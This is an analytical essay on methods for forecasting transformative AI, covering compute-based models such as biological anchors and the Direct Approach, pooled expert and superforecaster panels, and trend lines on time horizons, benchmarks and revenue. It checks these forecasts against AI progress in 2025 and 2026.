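Nature has produced general intelligence, so the computation that took may indicate how much a machine would need. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in that time. If machines learned as efficiently as people, training one would take about the same number of operations.

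Machines may learn far less efficiently, so Cotra considered six anchors.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in a brain as a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network comparable to the brain, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, learning from tasks of hours to days | 30% |
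| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain | 10% |

The horizon is how long a system must work before it gets feedback on its performance. Training a system on day-long tasks takes far more computation per round of feedback than training it to predict the next word. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

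The next step is to ask when someone could afford each requirement. If progress is steady,

years to wait = (R − A) / (a + h + s)

Here R is the training compute required with today's algorithms, and A is the compute used in the largest training run that anyone would pay for today, both in powers of ten. The yearly gains from better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending are a, h and s, also in powers of ten.

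Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years from 2025 until it reached a ceiling. Together, these rates amount to about 0.4 powers of ten a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, reports in a 2023 literature review that Cotra's estimates run from 10^24 to 10^52 operations. Crossing that range at 0.4 powers of ten a year would take about 70 years.

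Adding up the weighted anchors, which is a linear pool, gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The lifetime anchor alone would have implied transformative AI very soon, and the evolution anchor alone would have implied a wait of most of a century or more, so the 2052 median depends on how likely Cotra thinks each anchor is to be right.

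### Cotra's revisions, and what the model got wrong

In 2022 Cotra published an update with a median of 2040, a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. Cotra used the same framework but set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative and was more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. The median moved 12 years earlier in two years, and much of the change came from judgements about how to use the model.

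The assumed rate of algorithmic progress now looks much too slow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the published methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, which means the compute requirement halved every 13 months. Halving every two to three years would have produced a four- to eightfold gain. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the rate for the largest models may differ. The result also suggests that a forecaster who extrapolates "better algorithms" is mostly extrapolating improvements in data, which may run into different limits.

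Companies passed 10^24 operations in a single training run in 2022 without producing transformative AI, so the lowest estimates of the computation required were also too low. This error made the forecast too early, but the lifetime anchor had so little weight that it can have offset little of the error about algorithms, which made the forecast too late.

Cotra's direct judgements have recently been too cautious as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, Cotra says forecasts made in January for software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative. If the model and its designer's judgement both predict progress that is too slow, averaging them won't correct the error.

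### The Direct Approach

In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a model that derives the computation requirement from scaling laws rather than from a comparison with biology. Scaling laws relate the computation used to train a language model to its loss, the usual measure of its error in predicting text.

Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. The smaller the gap between a model's loss and this minimum, the more text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. The length needed is roughly proportional to one divided by the gap. The forecaster picks a length that would matter economically, such as that of a scientific paper. If a model could write whole papers that no judge could distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do much of the scientist's work. The scaling law gives the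 computation needed to make the gap small enough for writing of that length.

This is meant as an upper limit, since a system might do the work without imitating people so closely. The model therefore adjusts for human judges being much worse than ideal ones.

The Direct Approach replaced a guess about which part of biology to copy with a guess about how long a text has to be, and the choice of length has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the gap shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, which is close to DeepMind's 2022 scaling law. Making the text ten times longer requires a gap ten times smaller, which takes about 4.6 million times as much computation. Even if the combined effect of spending, hardware and algorithms grew tenfold every year, this would add almost seven years.

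With Epoch's default inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036, 16 years earlier than Cotra's original median. Hadshar explains that the inputs extend past trends and that the designers did not present the output as their overall opinion.

### Epoch's weighted review

Epoch AI's literature review is the clearest attempt to combine different kinds of AI timeline forecasts. It collected five forecasts from explicit models and five from judgement. Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts in each group by how much they trusted them, and the review averaged those weights.

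| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models pooled** | 8% | 27% | 2089 | |
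| *Judgement* | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 15% | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgement pooled** | 25% | 57% | 2045 | |

Three of the models take an outside view, relying on general historical rates and ignoring the details of current AI. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treat the years since 1956, when AI research began, as a run of failed attempts. The simplest rule, Laplace's, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after n failures. After 64 failures, that is about 1.5% for the next year, or 20% between 2020 and 2036. But Laplace's rule also implies that the first year of research had an even chance of success, which is far too high. If the first year's chance was one in 300, a similar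 rule gives only about 4% by 2036.

The phase-transition model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between earlier revolutions in production. The insights model counts major discoveries in AI since 1945 and extrapolates the trend. The fifth model estimates when people could simulate a whole human brain, which would be one route to transformative AI but not the most likely one.

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, treating each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. But several models could be partly right, and the weights assign no probability to all five being wrong. For the judgement forecasts, the review used the geometric mean of odds, on the view that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence they knew of.

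Staff at the institute disagreed a lot about how to weight the same five models. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applying the first person's weights to the table gives a 41% chance by 2050 and a median before 2070. The second person's weights give a 16% chance by 2050 and a median after 2100.

Another reason the pooled median is unstable is that the models' combined probability rises slowly, from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100. That is about half a point a year, so a five-point change in the probability moves the median by roughly nine years. Averaging the medians would have been worse, because the insights model's median is after 3000. Even with a weight of only 0.03, it would have made the average at least 28 years later.

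Some inputs are also less reliable than they appear. Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A reader pointed out that "more than 10%" is not 10%, so Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the last two figures. The curve gives a 10% chance by 2024 and 24% by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with what Karnofsky wrote. The inputs also cover different milestones. Samotsvety forecast a machine that could pass for a very capable person under hostile questioning, while the survey asked about machines that could do every task.

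### Forecasters who had read each other

A reader of the version that Epoch posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the forecasts were not independent. The reader said that Cotra and Karnofsky had heavily influenced each other through conversation, and that the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety already took biological anchors into account. The reader called this a severe "echo chamber effect" and therefore gave much more weight to outside views such as the semi-informative priors.

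The review contains evidence for the first part of this objection. It includes both Cotra's model and her personal forecast, and staff who trusted the model tended to trust the personal forecast too. Samotsvety's dates had become much earlier since its previous report, largely because its members had moved from outside-view models towards ones like Cotra's. With this much overlap, the five judgement forecasts may provide little more information than one independent forecast. Their medians all fall between 2039 and 2060, but this agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

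The second part doesn't follow so easily. Semi-informative priors are more independent because they ignore nearly everything known about how AI works. Independent errors help only if they aren't too large, as the straight line for gas and electricity output showed. The overlap is a good reason to treat the judgement forecasts as one or two opinions, but not by itself a reason to expect a later date.

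Epoch AI did not merge its two pooled forecasts, one from models and one from judgements. A plain average would give a 42% chance by 2050 and a median in the early 2060s, but it would count the models twice. The review describes the models as a starting point and the judgements as what people believed after taking such models and other evidence into account. Averaging would therefore pull the forecast back towards a view that those people had already considered and moved away from.

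### The same people, two answers

The tournament forecasters provide a better test because they forecast inputs to a compute-based model and also answered the final question directly, in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar put their forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach and kept Epoch's values for the other inputs.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
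|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, powers of ten a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs implied a probability 14 times as high as the one they gave when asked directly. For the experts, about a third of whom worked on neither AI nor existential risk, the implied probability was four times as high.

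One possible explanation for the gap, among several, is that the two numbers describe different events. The Direct Approach estimates when a sufficiently capable system will be trained. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak. World output has never grown nearly that fast in modern times, and regulation, slow adoption, or shortages of energy and materials might prevent a capable system from causing such growth.

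If such growth could come only from AI of the kind in the model, both answers can be right. They imply that, if a capable system exists by 2070, the superforecasters see a 7% chance (3.75 divided by 53) that the growth would follow by then, and the experts see a 25% chance. These are strong opinions about economics that people could debate directly.

Another explanation is that the forecasters reject the rest of the model. They supplied only three of its inputs and never endorsed the idea that enough computation produces transformative AI, or the Direct Approach's estimate of how much is enough. Someone can expect training runs to keep growing and still doubt that growth alone will produce transformative AI.

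The conversion also adds some error. Hadshar had to infer yearly spending growth from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and algorithmic progress from a question about image classification. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals, while the forecasters' are 90% intervals. But these differences seem too small to explain the gap between 4% and 53%.

Finally, the direct answers may be rough. The superforecasters who completed the later survey gave a median of 3.75% by 2070, but in the main tournament the same people had given the same event a median of 2.75% by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. People who start from historical economic growth will naturally arrive at a few per cent, and the differences between answers of 2%, 3% and 5% may mean little.

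Better inputs would have widened the gap. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Over a decade, growth of 6% to 11% a year would turn $35 million into $65 million to $99 million, while Epoch's range of growth rates would turn $60 million into $1.1 billion to about $40 billion. Some teams argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier in 2022.

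They were also cautious about algorithmic progress. The data they used showed a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or about 0.23 powers of ten a year. That rate is at the top of the experts' range and above the superforecasters' entire range. Several thought such a fast pace would be hard to sustain. Patel and Han's later figures imply about 0.27 powers of ten a year.

A plain average of the superforecasters' two answers is 28%, and the geometric mean of odds is 17%, but the two answers are estimates of different things. If the gap comes mainly from the definition, the chance of a capable system might be 53% and the chance of explosive growth 4%, so 28% would be far too low for the first and far too high for the second. A government that relied on it would prepare too little for dangerous systems, or borrow too much if it was counting on rapid growth to pay its debts. If the gap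 comes from doubts about the model, it would be more useful to ask the forecasters how much computation they think transformative AI needs than to average their answers.

### The break of 2026

Compute-based models depend on rates of progress, and in 2026 one of those rates seemed to change abruptly. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

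Cotra now works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and helped analyse the figures there. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

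Standard scaling laws suggest the opposite, that loss should fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady rate. With the exponent used above, every tenfold increase in computation closes 29% of the remaining gap. A gap of 0.30 falls to 0.21 and then to 0.15, so each step reduces loss by less than the one before.

If a model was built on the older rate, how far its forecast should change depends on how long the faster rate lasts. Suppose transformative AI requires six more powers of ten of effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and effective computation has been growing by one power of ten a year. At that rate, the wait is six years. If the sevenfold speed-up means that effective computation now grows by seven powers of ten a year, and this is permanent, the wait is about ten months. If the faster growth lasts six months and then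 returns to the old rate, the wait is three years. The same data point is therefore consistent with dates more than five years apart.

Much of the burst may well have been a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then quickly used computing power it already had.

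The figures fit this account fairly well. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 when OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the old rate of 0.022 a year is mostly an average of one early step and a long plateau. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the second half of 2026, loss fell by a little over 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate. For anyone who accepts the catch-up explanation, this is probably a better guide than seven times the old rate.

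OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about three years at the old rate, a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, and five months at the 2026 rate.

Evidence from a second company, Anthropic, is mixed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test sample is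 small.

### Loss and ability

A larger problem for compute-based models is that capability has risen without a matching fall in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that forecast leaves out reinforcement learning.

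In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve for reasons other than better pretraining. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose about half as fast as the best scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a forecast based only on pretraining misses about half of the progress.

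Changes in pretraining loss also fit poorly with the timing of changes in capabilities. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved for most of that period. Loss then began to fall quickly, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss.

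A forecaster who relied on loss would therefore have expected too little progress from 2023 to 2025 and might expect too much now. This problem especially affects the Direct Approach, which uses loss to decide when a system is capable enough. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Some later models instead base the capability requirement on observed performance. For instance, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, or the revenue it earns.

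## Expert panels and trend lines tested on AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can score a compute-based forecast of transformative AI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026. The largest set comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. About once a month, the institute asks the panel to forecast AI's abilities, use and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute counts 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists among them. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

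For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each panellist's three figures and combine the distributions in a linear pool. Across all these quantities, 51% of the pooled variance came from disagreement between panellists and 49% from each panellist's uncertainty.

Little of that disagreement was between professions. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on every question about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Pooling economists with computer scientists therefore enlarged the panel without adding much variety to its forecasts. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts and expected less progress on 26%.

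### What the panel expected

The table compares the groups' medians with events up to autumn 2026. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that often take mathematicians hours or days, and the LiveCodeBench Pro question covers only that test's hard programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes four times out of five. Todd is the source for several of the outcomes.

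| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
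| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | close to experts | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $105 billion by August 2026 |

Most of these questions are in the table because the outcome passed the forecast before the deadline, which can only happen when the forecast was too low. The two questions with a 2025 deadline are a fairer test. On both, more than three-quarters of the experts gave a median below the outcome. But the typical expert still considered these outcomes plausible, with a middle 50% range of 23% to 41% for FrontierMath and 2.5% to 6% for work hours. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

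The programming result is less precise than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, which means it solved five problems. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight. A model able to solve a third of such problems would solve between two and eight of the 15 about 95% of the time. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to two problems, which was clearly too low, but it's hard to say by how much.

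FrontierMath also changed during the forecast period. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems that the panel's question covers and removed five more. If every correction had changed the accepted answer, a perfect model could have scored only about 57% on the old version. Many corrections may have been minor, but some of the rise to 94% probably came from the changes to the test.

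AI may also beat superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than LEAP's superforecasters predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes their median forecast as 2028, the earliest of any group. The Forecasting Research Institute found likely parity in July 2026, but the forecast was for AI to exceed the superforecasters' score.

### One wrong figure, shown to everyone

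The panel underestimated the use of AI at work because the institute gave it a low baseline. Panellists were told that generative AI assisted 2.0% of US work hours in September 2024. The economics paper behind that figure was later revised, and its new midpoint was 4.1% for November 2024.

The experts' median of 4% for 2025 therefore meant a doubling from the figure they had seen. Use rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the experts overestimated growth but started from a figure that was far too low. Asking more people wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same figure, much as the euro-area forecasters all used the same oil price. A trend line fitted to the original data would also have started too low.

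### How METR measures a time horizon and extends it

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

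The second step plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or almost elevenfold growth a year. Extending the line assumes the doubling time stays fixed, so the forecast depends heavily on how far back the analyst starts the fit.

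A trend projection also depends on which models the analyst includes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's 80% time horizons to the end of 2030 from ten of the 32 models in the data, chosen because their names contain "gpt". This gives a consistent series from one company but leaves out every competitor that was ahead at some point.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) disputes the exponential trend and fits METR's data with a model in which progress levels off unless there are significant breakthroughs. An S-shaped version of that model fitted past horizons much better than the exponential version did, and it forecast a plateau in the near future. But as the publication curves showed, a close fit to past data is weak evidence of where growth will stop. The best 80% horizon doubled in spring 2026, so averaging the paper's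 forecast with the exponential one would have been less accurate than using the exponential forecast alone.

The panel's forecast closely resembles METR's older trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months from that date gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the experts' median. Doubling every 3.5 months gives 7.9 hours. Both figures assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the achievement to April and says his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems on track.

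For later dates, the panel expected slower progress than either trend implies. The older trend reaches an eight-hour horizon in September 2027 and the faster one around the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean the horizon doubled only about once every three years.

### Trend lines on benchmarks and revenue

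A single benchmark makes a poor trend line, since models score near zero for a while, improve quickly and then run out of questions. Epoch AI's capability index gets round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. Because the same models take several tests, the fit can compare a model that took only an old, easy test with one that took only a new, hard one. The paper found growth of 0.55 units a year and extended it three years, to October 2028. That corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper itself warns that the trend may already have changed.

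The index has risen faster since 2024, according to later work by Epoch AI that Todd cites. In January 2026, Cotra extended this faster trend on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adding 15.5 points a year to the index's then-current high of 154 to forecast 169 by the end of 2026. (The published index uses larger units than the paper.) The same line gives 165 for mid-September, when the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A straight line through the recent data was therefore about one point too low after eight months.

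Backtests, which fit a method to older models and measure how well it predicts newer ones, offer a more systematic check. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods this way. One that did well extends a straight line through the Elo ratings of leading models, then uses an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. The Elo ratings come from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The S-curve keeps the forecast below 100%, while a straight line through the scores can exceed it. The method also needs only release dates and public ratings. A forecast based on one model family's computing power would miss improvements in algorithms between families and come out too low.

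FrontierMath allows a rough backtest of the panel against simple trends. The best score in Epoch AI's own tests rose from 19% in mid-April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, eight and a half months later. Another eight and a half months ends in mid-September 2026.

| Forecast for September 2026 | Score | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (line between their medians for 2025 and 2027) | 40% | 54 points |
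| Straight line through the 2025 scores | 62% | 32 points |
| S-curve through the 2025 scores | 67% | 27 points |
| Average of the experts and the S-curve | 53% | 41 points |
| Actual score | 94% | – |

The comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage because they answered before the year-end score was available. Even so, all three forecasts were too low and the S-curve came closest, so any average of them would have been less accurate than the S-curve alone.

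OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue followed its trend more closely than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for the end of 2026, which would have meant revenue tripling again, as in 2024. Repeating the growth of 2025 would have given more than $120 billion.

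The companies were also cautious. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. Since OpenAI was the larger company at the start of the year, those plans add up to less than $93 billion. Budgets are often conservative on purpose, but averaging them with the superforecasters' median would not have improved the forecast, because the two figures were nearly the same.

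### Halfway between two trends

Todd's October 2026 review compares his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August. He was more optimistic than most panellists but still underestimated the pace of progress on several questions. For instance, he expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they were close to that more than three years early.

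One reason he gives is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the older one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but the faster one held.

Suppose the best 50% time horizon is one hour in March 2025 and someone wants a forecast for the end of 2026, 21 months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles three times and the forecast is 8 hours. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it doubles six times and the forecast is 64 hours. The midpoint between three and six doublings is four and a half, which gives a forecast of about 23 hours.

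The halfway forecast lies between the two guesses it came from, so it can never be less accurate than both. But whichever trend holds, it is less accurate than the guess based on that trend. Under the 30% rule from the studies of old technology forecasts, it would fail in both cases, while backing either trend would succeed in one.

It was still a reasonable hedge. Measured in doublings and squared, the halfway forecast's error is 2.25 in either case. Backing one trend has an error of 0 if it holds and 9 if it doesn't, which averages 4.5 when the two are equally likely. Backing the faster trend alone becomes the better choice only if the forecaster is more than 75% sure of it, because a 25% chance of an error of 9 is again 2.25. With about a year of data on the faster trend, that would have been a bold level of confidence. (If errors aren't squared, hedging and guessing cost the same at even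 odds, so the case for the hedge depends on large misses being especially harmful.)

A linear pool would have represented the same uncertainty better by putting half the probability near 8 hours and half near 64, so a planner could prepare for both.

Even experienced forecasters were still making middle-of-the-range predictions a year later. In January 2026 Cotra, again on Planned Obsolescence, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on the same site.

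Todd's other mistake was misjudging the shape of benchmark curves. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as two points of progress, when at low scores it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that. Using an S-curve would have prevented the second mistake, but choosing a different curve would not have helped him predict which trend would hold.

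### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd's forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

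Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd says that formal validation could take several years.

The first two medians are about what the historical rate alone would imply. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030. Several of the less optimistic panellists argued from this record, but it reflects how fast human mathematicians solved such problems, and there was no reason to expect that rate to persist once machines could do the work. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which in their view made 2027 nearly impossible. They were partly forecasting the institute's procedures, so pooling their forecasts with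 the rest mixed answers to two different questions.

The best public clue was a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his team and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. More optimistic panellists often cited this. The pessimists mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about such problems. A competitor produced the solution 20 months after the DeepMind statement.

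| Forecast | Even chance by | Years too late |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | 28 |
| LEAP experts, August to September 2025 | about 2038 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 2046 | 20 |

The LEAP date is an interpolation between the medians for 2030 and 2040. LEAP also counted substantial help from AI, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone, so the two surveys disagreed by less than the gap between their dates. Averaging the two dates only averaged their errors. The less optimistic LEAP panellists often argued that the methods behind language models could not produce mathematics of this kind, while most of the more optimistic ones thought incremental improvements would be enough. Todd admits he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and original insight.

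### The AI 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better in a survey opened in December 2024 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% intervals. Most participants were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

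| Question | Known at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
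| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. People forecast AI benchmarks better here than in any of the other contests so far, which is evidence against a general rule that forecasters underestimate AI.

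The participants were not a typical crowd, and their optimism about the long run may have happened to suit a year of fast progress. But Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, though the difference was well within chance.

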